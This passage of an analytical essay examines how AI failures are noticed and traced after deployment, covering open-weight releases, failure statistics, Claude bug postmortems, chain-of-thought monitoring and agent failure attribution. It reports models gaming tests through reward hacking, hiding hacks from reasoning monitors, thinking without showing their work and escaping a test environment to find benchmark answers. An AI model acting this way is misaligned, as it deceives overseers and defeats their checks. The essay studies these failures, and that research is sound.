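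The definition excludes any AI that could quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people, since retraining might then be impossible. Christiano wanted to separate a manageable part of the alignment problem from catastrophes, and he doesn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. One commenter later argued that existing techniques had largely solved the manageable part. That seems too optimistic, because retraining doesn't help much if it rewards the wrong thing, and Christiano warned in 2026 that systems are learning to game their grading.

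Low-stakes settings can still be unsafe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. It could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" if people didn't understand what the AI was doing at each step. An organisation could become permanently dependent on AI in this way if each department kept handing over one more task, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody remained who could do the work without it.

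### Open-weight models

People can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't recall those copies, so rollback (withdrawing a released version and restoring an earlier one) works only for users who choose it. Users can also retrain their copies, which may remove safeguards or add abilities the developer left out.

This loss of control has advantages. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps it even if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model, and it can return to an older version. Outside researchers can examine the model closely. Society can also adapt to harm from a model that can't be recalled. If criminals use an open model to attack a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can repair the flaw, which stops that attack on every computer that installs the repair, although there is no comparably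 quick remedy for a new disease.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its hacking abilities for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of other open-weight ones, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the evaluators gave K3 initial access to a deliberately vulnerable network, and it completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot later released the weights.

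In August, K3 attracted attention for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot could apply that lesson to its next model, but not to copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, saying it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models could do. It also compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

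| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

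Moonshot met its own aim on this test, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher. An attacker who could already use DeepSeek's model gains less from K3.1 Pro than one might infer from the 81 per cent. But if every developer stays just below the best open model, this standard does not reduce the existing risk.

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps first and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. This short form of staged access gave it at most twelve days to withdraw the model. Twelve days may be enough to notice an obvious fault, but probably not a misuse that takes criminals months to develop. Once people can download the weights, Moonshot can protect the public only through what it has already removed from the model.

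### What a record of survival shows

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that records of past disasters can mislead, because nobody is left to record a catastrophe that kills every observer. People who estimate the risk of asteroid impacts or supervolcanoes from past frequencies will therefore underestimate the risk of the deadliest ones. Humanity's record of surviving every technological failure so far can likewise mislead us about whether the next one will be survivable.

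Suppose disaster strikes half of a thousand planets with civilisations, and only one in ten of the civilisations struck survives. That leaves 500 civilisations that had no disaster and 50 that survived one. Only 9 per cent of these 550 find a disaster in their history, although the true risk was 50 per cent.

Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes the claim that this effect biases people's estimates of risk. A calculation shows why someone might disagree with Ćirković and colleagues. Suppose people think they are equally likely to live on a safe planet or on a dangerous one, where there was a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that would have killed everyone. They then find that they are alive and that no disaster has happened. The probability that their planet is dangerous falls to

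(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

The probability would fall to the same figure if the disaster had been survivable and people had seen that it didn't happen, so how deadly it would have been makes no difference. The shadow appears only if people take their own existence for granted. An empty record is then certain on either kind of planet, so they learn nothing from it and the probability stays at one half.

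Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, but the critics seem to have the better argument here. A prisoner who survives a firing squad unhurt has good reason to think the soldiers meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed his own death.

Even without an anthropic shadow, past survival can be weak evidence that future failures will be survivable. If people have survived a hundred independent failures, the chance that the next one is terminal could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one terminal failure in the next 23 would be about even. Real records are even weaker evidence, because failures of the same model aren't always independent and the systems so far have been less capable than the ones people are worried about.

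Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more informative than survival alone. Suppose ten incidents each get past two of a system's three safeguards, and the last safeguard works nine times in ten. People then have only a 35 per cent chance of getting through all ten unharmed. If they do, a record that counts only harm will be perfect, and it will take a record of the near misses to show that they were lucky.

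### Whether dangerous failures start small

Before a disaster happens, investigators could trace each serious incident back to see whether an earlier model had shown a milder form of the same failure, and whether correcting it would have prevented the serious one. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan count that year's escapes as early, clumsy versions of something worse, but OpenAI's earlier models had simply stopped at restrictions that its long-running model got past.

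Forecasts would be a stricter test, because investigators who already know the outcome can usually find something that looks like a warning. Before training a new model, a developer could write down which failures it expected and how severe they would be, based on the previous model, and later publish how the forecast compared with what happened. Accurate forecasts over several generations would support learning by deployment. But if a model could hide its worst failures, the forecasts might look accurate while the hidden danger grew.

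Developers could also measure how quickly dangerous abilities improve. If successive models copied themselves out of a sealed test network in 0, 5, 20 and 60 per cent of attempts, developers would see many failed escapes before success became likely. If the rate went from 0 to 90 per cent in one generation, they would see almost none. Kimi's score on Moonshot's hacking test rose from 33.3 to 81 per cent in a little over three months, even after the cuts. This rise shows how large one step between released models can be, although hacking scores don't measure the ability to escape human control.

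A severe failure with no milder predecessor would be strong evidence against the view that dangerous failures start small. The absence of such failures can't support that view as strongly. Ten generations without one would still be compatible, by the same 95 per cent standard, with a chance of up to 26 per cent that the next generation produces one.

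## Which failures get noticed

Supporters of deployment expect wide use to reveal faults, while Wentworth expects the most important ones to stay hidden however many people use a system. Events in 2025 and 2026 partly support both views. Users noticed faults in Anthropic's products that the company's tests had missed, but a training run at Google made a model's cheating harder to see while the cheating increased.

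### How a failure stays silent

Some failures go unnoticed because they are rare. Testers may never see them, and a user who sees one may assume it was a one-off. Other failures take a long time to appear. If an AI tutor leaves pupils slightly worse at writing on their own, the effect may take two years to show. By then the company will probably have replaced the model several times, and the school may have changed its teaching too.

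Harm can also be too small for each victim to notice. A billing system that overcharges a million households by £2 a year takes £2 million annually, but few people would miss £2. Sometimes the victims have no contact with anyone who could fix the system. Suppose an employer's AI screening tool marks down job applicants who took time off to care for a relative. The employer is satisfied because the shortlisted candidates are good, and the rejected applicants can't compare their rejections with anyone else's.

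Many AI outputs look right when they are wrong. In the hospital example, a summary that omits a penicillin allergy looks like a correct summary for a patient with no allergies. A doctor could notice the omission only by reading the full record, which is the work the hospital bought the software to avoid. User ratings don't help if people like the fault, as many did in early tests of the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025.

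Training can remove the visible sign of a fault without fixing the fault. The same thing happened to Wentworth's software executive, who paid for fewer error messages and got them while the faults remained. A model might also deliberately hide what it is doing. This is the hardest case, because the model can adapt how it hides to the methods people use to catch it.

With enough use, a rare fault will eventually occur. But if nobody can recognise it when it happens, more use makes it happen more often without getting it noticed.

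### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of n independent uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level:

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 test conversations without a failure, a developer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a week, that still allows up to 300,000 failures a week. This estimate also depends on the tests resembling real use, so tests in English without failures are weak evidence about the failure rate in Hindi.

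| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Occurrences in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 30 million | 100 |

If users report 1 per cent of the 100 failures in the bottom row, the developer receives one report in the first week. If one in 10,000 of the other conversations leads to a complaint, that report arrives along with 100,000 others. It could easily get lost, as the warning from Davis-Besse did, and it might take several weeks of reports for anyone to see a pattern.

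Nuclear regulators had too few trials to confirm that reactors met a safety target. Morone and Woodhouse point out that this would take a hundred reactors centuries of operation. If the target is at most one core meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, the formula requires 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or three hundred years for a hundred reactors. An AI company with a billion conversations a week collects thirty million in about five hours. Its difficulty is noticing failures, because a subtly wrong answer isn't obvious the way a meltdown is.

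The formula can take account of this. If people recognise only a share d of the failures that occur, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

A million uses with no known failure suggest a failure rate below 3 in a million if people would have recognised every failure, but only below 300 in a million if they would have recognised one in a hundred. If they would have recognised none, a clean record of any length is no evidence of a low failure rate.

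### Estimating failures that testing has not produced

Developers can fix or prepare for the failures they find in testing. They also need to know how often users will meet a kind of failure that testing never produced. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, start from a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. If many of the species on their list have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. For AI failures, the estimate is

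chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / sessions tested

Suppose testers run 10,000 sessions and find forty kinds of failure, twelve of which appear only once. The estimated chance that a later session will involve a kind of failure the testers never saw is then 12 in 10,000, or 0.12 per cent. In a million sessions after release, that would be about 1,200 sessions.

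In practice, developers check results as they go and stop when the estimate looks low enough. This makes them likely to stop during a lucky run, when the estimate is too low. Li and colleagues therefore designed an upper limit that stays valid however often developers check it.

Their method works like a gambler who bets that new kinds of failure are rarer than some rate, such as one session in a thousand. In the simplest version, the gambler's money grows by 0.1 per cent after each session without a new kind of failure and almost disappears when one occurs. If new kinds appeared at least once in a thousand sessions, the gambler would not make money on average and would have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by twenty. A twentyfold gain is therefore good evidence that the rate is lower. It takes about 3,000 consecutive sessions without a new kind of failure, the same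 number that the 3/n formula gives. Li and colleagues spread the bets over many sizes and starting points, so that an early failure doesn't ruin the gambler and the upper limit on the rate can fall as testers find more of the problems.

The method gave tighter limits than simple versions of Good's method on SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with AI coding agents. It also has versions for test tasks that differ from real use in a known way, and for cases where another AI model labels most of the failures and people check only some of the labels.

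This method improves on stopping when testers feel they have seen enough, but it counts only what somebody labels as a failure. If the testers judged the hospital's summaries without opening the patients' records, they would find no missing allergies, and the summariser would score very well. The method also estimates how often new kinds of failure will occur, but not how much harm they will do. It would also fail if a model behaved well because it could tell it was being tested, since the developer wouldn't know how the tests differed from real use.

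### Three bugs in Claude, August to September 2025

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two periods in which its products got worse without its tests showing why. The first began on 5 August 2025, when a routing error started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the error at first affected about 0.8 per cent of that model's requests. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. On 29 August, a change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

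Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. It fixed the routing error on 4 September and announced on 12 September that it had found the causes of all the reported problems. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

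InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three bugs whose effects initially looked like normal variation. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the bugs produced different symptoms on each, so the early reports were confusing, with some users complaining of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

In *Anthropic*, a commentary on the postmortem, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation of why its evaluations missed the decline. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a single bad step may not spoil the final answer. Arithmetic suggests that random variation in scores could also have hidden the decline. On a test of a thousand questions where a model usually scores 80 per cent, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that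 sent 0.8 per cent of requests to the wrong server would have lowered the score by less than 0.7 points, even if every one of those requests had produced a wrong answer. The test would probably have missed such a fault.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the problem. A user who submitted a complaint both alerted the company and gave it a failure to study. A failure nobody complains about is therefore harder to investigate as well as harder to notice. The rules protect people who tell Claude about their health or their work, and dropping them just to find bugs sooner would be a mistake.

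### Three changes to Claude Code, March to April 2026

The second period lasted about six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the models, not to the models themselves.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
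| An instruction to write briefly | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic knew about the first change's drawback because its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence in return for much shorter waits, and it explained the change to users in the product. It misjudged how much people would mind. After users complained, it made the setting easier to see, but most kept the new default, and Anthropic eventually restored the old one.

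The second change contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it kept clearing the reasoning at every turn after that. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. Some also complained of reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic thinks had the same cause.

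This bug got through human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which testers are probably less likely to try than new ones. Two unrelated experiments also hid it inside the company, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

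The third change was an instruction to keep the model's text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing the instructions one line at a time. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop in performance with the length limits in place, and the company withdrew them.

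InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected different users at different times, so people described very different symptoms. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response, while a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Willison's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) notes that the complaints turned out to reflect real problems.

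Anthropic's initial doubts were understandable, since some people complain about any popular product even when nothing has changed. A company can settle such doubts by leaving a small random group of users on the old version. If the other users complain more than this group, the change is probably responsible. Anthropic has promised something similar for changes that might make the model less capable, with gradual releases and longer trial periods. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

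Both episodes are good evidence for learning by deployment. The failures were survivable, users found problems that extensive testing had missed, and Anthropic says that users' feedback and reproducible examples ultimately allowed it to find and fix the 2026 problems. But programmers are about the best users a company could have for finding failures. Many use the tool all day and know what it used to do well, they can check its work by running the code, and they complain loudly online. The rejected job applicant can do none of this. If even expert users needed weeks to convince the company that something was wrong, less visible failures could last much longer.

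### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models reason in writing before they answer, and developers can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended this monitoring as a promising but imperfect safeguard. They warned that it may be fragile, because choices developers make for other reasons could stop the text from revealing what a model is doing.

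Google reported an example in October 2026. Models in training sometimes engage in reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to repair a program might change the program's tests so that they always pass. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

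Suppose the model began with 100 hacks in a given number of tasks, and that hacks increased by the same proportion as the signs of them. It would end with 126 hacks in the same number of tasks. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61 per cent drop would then have come from the model using fewer of the telltale words when it discussed a hack. Anyone monitoring the run by counting those words would have thought that hacking had fallen sharply, when it had increased.

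Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The model could have learned to leave certain words out of its reasoning without meaning to deceive anyone, because training favoured reasoning that didn't contain them. The effect is the same for a developer who relies on the reasoning, but a model that planned to hide its hacks might also have removed the signs of them from its solutions, and this one didn't. Google could count the silent hacks only because those signs were still there, so none of the figures would include a hack that left no trace in either the reasoning or the solution.

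It was also a small run, not part of any production model, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be in one. Even at the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so reading its reasoning was still useful, though less reliable than before.

OpenAI found in experiments that penalising a model for bad thoughts doesn't remove all its bad behaviour and can teach it to hide its intentions. It recommended judging only what models do and leaving their reasoning alone. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this may not be enough, because a model can learn to write innocent-looking reasoning even if its trainers never penalise the reasoning directly. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may apply the same style to its reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning also tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so rewarding the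 answers also reinforces the reasoning. The paper offers ways to reduce both effects.

### Whether models can hide their reasoning

A model can conceal something from a person who reads its reasoning only by controlling what it writes there or by doing the important thinking without writing it down. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, reported that leading models were poor at controlling their reasoning even when told to, which made easy concealment less likely.

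By November OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) found that better basic training and some design changes let models work out more without writing anything. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think this has already begun with OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues that asked developers to report such changes.

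Monitoring would be much less effective if developers could no longer rely on a model's reasoning. When OpenAI compared monitoring methods, reading the reasoning worked far better than watching only the model's actions and answers. OpenAI also found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, so developers may be able to make up for some of the loss by having models reason at greater length.

The decline may also be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and all three became easier to monitor. This is encouraging, but researchers had produced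 those problems on purpose and knew what to look for.

Sometimes nobody has thought to measure the relevant ability. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark for measuring that control didn't exist. A model that can control its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding anything, but people who took its reasoning at face value were relying on a limitation the model didn't have.

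### Monitoring real use

AI companies can also study how people use their models without reading the conversations. Anthropic's system, Anthropic Insights, groups conversations by subject and reports only each group's description and size. This should help companies notice common problems that nobody reports, such as thousands of people asking for the same kind of medical advice and then correcting the answer. It will probably help less with a fault that occurs a hundred times in a billion conversations, because so few cases may never form their own group.

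Developers can also look for failures before release by replaying real requests. Li and colleagues describe work by Williams and colleagues (2026), who run a new model on past user interactions to estimate how often known kinds of misbehaviour would occur. Replaying requests makes tests more realistic and harms nobody, but it can't show how users would have reacted to the new model's answers or what would have happened weeks later.

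A company can depend on an outsider to notice a security failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used a flaw to access Anthropic models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Nobody appears to have done serious harm with the access. The flaw stayed open for several weeks until an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026, and the company then contained the problem within 90 minutes. Better detection might have ended the access weeks earlier, while a faster response would have made almost no difference to how long it lasted.

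### Telling an absent failure from an unseen one

To show that a class of failure is absent, a developer has to show that people would have noticed it. The most direct way is to plant failures and count how many people catch. Suppose the hospital has processed 60,000 summaries without finding a missing allergy. It then deletes an allergy from each of 200 practice summaries and mixes them into the staff's usual checks. If the staff catch 190, d is 0.95, and the real rate of omissions is probably below about 1 in 19,000. If they catch only 10, d is 0.05, and the real rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000 despite the same clean record. The planted omissions have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the hospital will overestimate d.

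Two separate searches for failures can help to estimate how many remain unnoticed. Suppose users report 40 faulty summaries, and auditors who check a random selection from the same period find 50, of which users had reported 10. Users had reported one in five of the faults the auditors found, so their 40 reports suggest about 200 faults altogether. The two searches found 80 different faults, which leaves about 120 that nobody has noticed. If the same faults are hard for both users and auditors to recognise, the true number is higher.

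Detecting slow or thinly spread harm calls for a comparison with people who don't use the system. An education authority could introduce the AI tutor in a random half of its schools and, two years later, test how well pupils in both halves write without help. For the screening software, the employer could ask people to reassess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the AI's scores. Both methods can detect harm that the victims haven't noticed.

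Of the classes of failure, developers are furthest from being able to rule out deliberate concealment. They can train a model to hide a particular aim and see whether a separate team of investigators finds it. The evidence would be most convincing if investigators repeatedly caught concealment that skilled opponents had designed to beat them, and if their methods still worked when the model's written reasoning was misleading. Developers would have to repeat the exercise for each more capable model, because they could not rely on the previous result if the new model were better at hiding.

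## Which failures can be traced to a cause

After people notice a failure, they still have to work out what to change. Asking what caused an AI system's failure can mean asking any of four questions: whether the system contributed to the harm, which step or component went wrong, what in training made the model behave that way, and whether removing that cause would prevent a repeat. Developers can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the next, and may then repair the wrong thing.

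Suppose a patient reacts to penicillin after a doctor relied on a summary that left out the allergy. The summariser contributed if the doctor would otherwise have seen the allergy in the full record and prescribed something else. But knowing this doesn't identify which part of the system failed, because the scanning software may have lost a page before the model received it. If the log shows that the page reached the model, the model dropped the line, but the reason it drops such lines can't be found in the log. Perhaps raters in training preferred short summaries. The developer could tell raters to stop rewarding brevity, and the next model might still leave out allergies because it learned to do so from summaries that older models had written.

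People can also prevent a failure from recurring without finding its deeper cause. The hospital could have a pharmacist check every summary for missing allergies. But a model that leaves out allergies because it learned to be brief probably leaves out doses too, and the pharmacist wouldn't be checking for those.

### Proving that a chatbot contributed

Showing that an AI system contributed to a harm is especially hard when the harm came about through a person's own decision. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Under California law, the parents have to show that the chatbot was probably a substantial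 factor in his death, but it need not be the only cause. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so the lawyers have to argue from chat logs, medical history and expert opinion. A verdict for the parents would establish that the product contributed, but not what in its training produced the answers. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a similar case brought by a Florida mother, so no jury decided what part, if any, the chatbot had played in her son's death.

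### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of tracing a model's habit to its training. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

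With GPT-5.4, a few months later, the creatures became much more frequent, and OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response with this setting as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

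The model had instructions to be playful in this setting, which explained part of the habit. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that didn't. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, tended to give higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets, so OpenAI had been rewarding these mentions without knowing it.

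OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so the reward alone could not explain goblins in other conversations. During training, however, mentions without those instructions had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them, and OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Reusing the model's outputs could then spread it further. Some of the model's writing became training data for a later stage, and a model trained on goblins became more likely to write about them. OpenAI found many examples in the data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

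OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company still shipped it with the fault. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its programming tool Codex to suppress them.

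The evidence about the reward is strong. How the habit spread is less certain, because OpenAI doesn't report a training run that removed only the reward. The parallel rise is consistent with transfer, but something else in training that favoured goblins everywhere could also have caused it.

Several features made this habit easy to trace. A computer can count a word in millions of conversations. Mentions of goblins had been rare, so an increase stood out, as the DES cancer did among young women. Most of the mentions came from one setting, which suggested where to look. OpenAI could also still check how the reward scored particular outputs.

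A subtler trait, such as agreeing with users slightly too readily, would have few of these advantages. It can't be detected by searching for a particular word, so someone has to judge whether each agreement was deserved. Suppose a model agrees wrongly in 10 per cent of answers and twenty rewards each contribute a twentieth of the problem. Removing one reward would lower the rate to 9.5 per cent. To detect that difference reliably, the developer would need about 55,000 judged answers from each version of the model, and would have to train a new version for every reward it wanted to test.

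### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

An AI agent may take dozens or hundreds of steps before anyone sees that it has failed. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, while an agent can make a bad decision at step 7 that nobody notices until step 50. By then the agent has made many more decisions that depend on it.

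Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the mistake that caused a failure. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. In each log, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. A language model then tried to find both by reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly splitting it in two and choosing the half judged to contain the mistake. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

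Results have improved since then, but the exact step is still hard to find. In *DeFA* (2026), three language models used the step-by-step method on the benchmark's 184 failures. They named the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of cases and the exact step in 22 to 27 per cent. In about 60 per cent of cases, the step they named was within three steps of the right one, so an engineer who read that step and the three on either side would find the mistake more often than not. This would save a lot of time in a log of a hundred steps.

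*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method identified the step responsible for a failure more accurately than the other methods it compares, on both the hand-built and the algorithm-generated systems in the benchmark. But every method tested was much worse at identifying the responsible step than the responsible agent. A language model that screened the logs directly found the exact step in only 19 per cent of the hand-built cases and 29 per cent of the generated ones.

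Failures are hard to trace partly because they are hard to label. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that marking the decisive step is expensive and often ambiguous, and may take considerable expertise in the task. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then fails, so the cause of each failure is known. *ReCast* (2026) reports that the benchmark contains 12,326 of these failed runs.

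Real failures can be harder to trace. If an agent misreads the customer's address and also orders the wrong product, the delivery still fails if someone corrects only one mistake, so no single step meets the definition of decisive. Causes can also overlap in time, as the three changes to Claude Code did. Investigators also often don't know what the right answer would have been. *BLADE* (2026) therefore tests attribution methods without giving them the right answer, and it removes background data that could reveal where someone planted an error.

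### Model faults and faults around the model

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and concluded that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. If a developer retrains the model after such a failure, the model may learn to work around a broken tool, and the workaround may become a fault when someone repairs the tool.

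*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the food-delivery company Keeta tries to avoid this with its customer-service agent. Another AI model inspects the agent's conversations for failures, and a separate reviewer must confirm each one. The system looks for the cause before it changes anything.

| Cause of the failure | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It repeats the mistake with the same information and working tools | Train it on a corrected decision |
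| The policy or prompt | The instructions are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite them |
| A tool or the software around the model | Data arrives in the wrong form or goes to the wrong place | Fix the software |
| The inspection | The evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Discard the verdict and recalibrate the inspector |
| The infrastructure | A request timed out or a file is missing | Restore the service |

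Only failures in the top row become training data. If a model error follows an earlier tool error in the same conversation, the case still goes to the tool's maintainers, because the model was already working from bad information. When the system can't isolate a cause, it records several causes or "unknown".

Over five rounds of retraining, confirmed failures fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent of the conversations in a fixed test. GPT-5.4, the model Keeta wanted to replace, had a rate of 4.60 per cent. This is good evidence that the whole process works for ordinary customer-service faults. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from tracing causes, because Jiang and colleagues compared only ways of training on the corrections.

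### Changing one thing and running it again

Keeta's system separates causes partly by controlled replay. Investigators use a saved record to return the run to a point before the failure, change one thing and let the agent continue. If repairing a tool makes the failure go away but substituting another model doesn't, the tool probably caused it.

Developers can test whether something caused an agent's failure by changing it and restarting the agent from the same moment. Accident investigators cannot do this; they could not rerun the night of the Bhopal leak with one valve repaired. Developers usually need many replays, and can run hundreds, because an agent may act differently each time even if nothing has changed. If it fails in 80 per cent of replays and a change reduces this to 40 per cent, 25 runs of each version will usually show the difference. If the change reduces it only to 70 per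 cent, they need about 290 runs of each.

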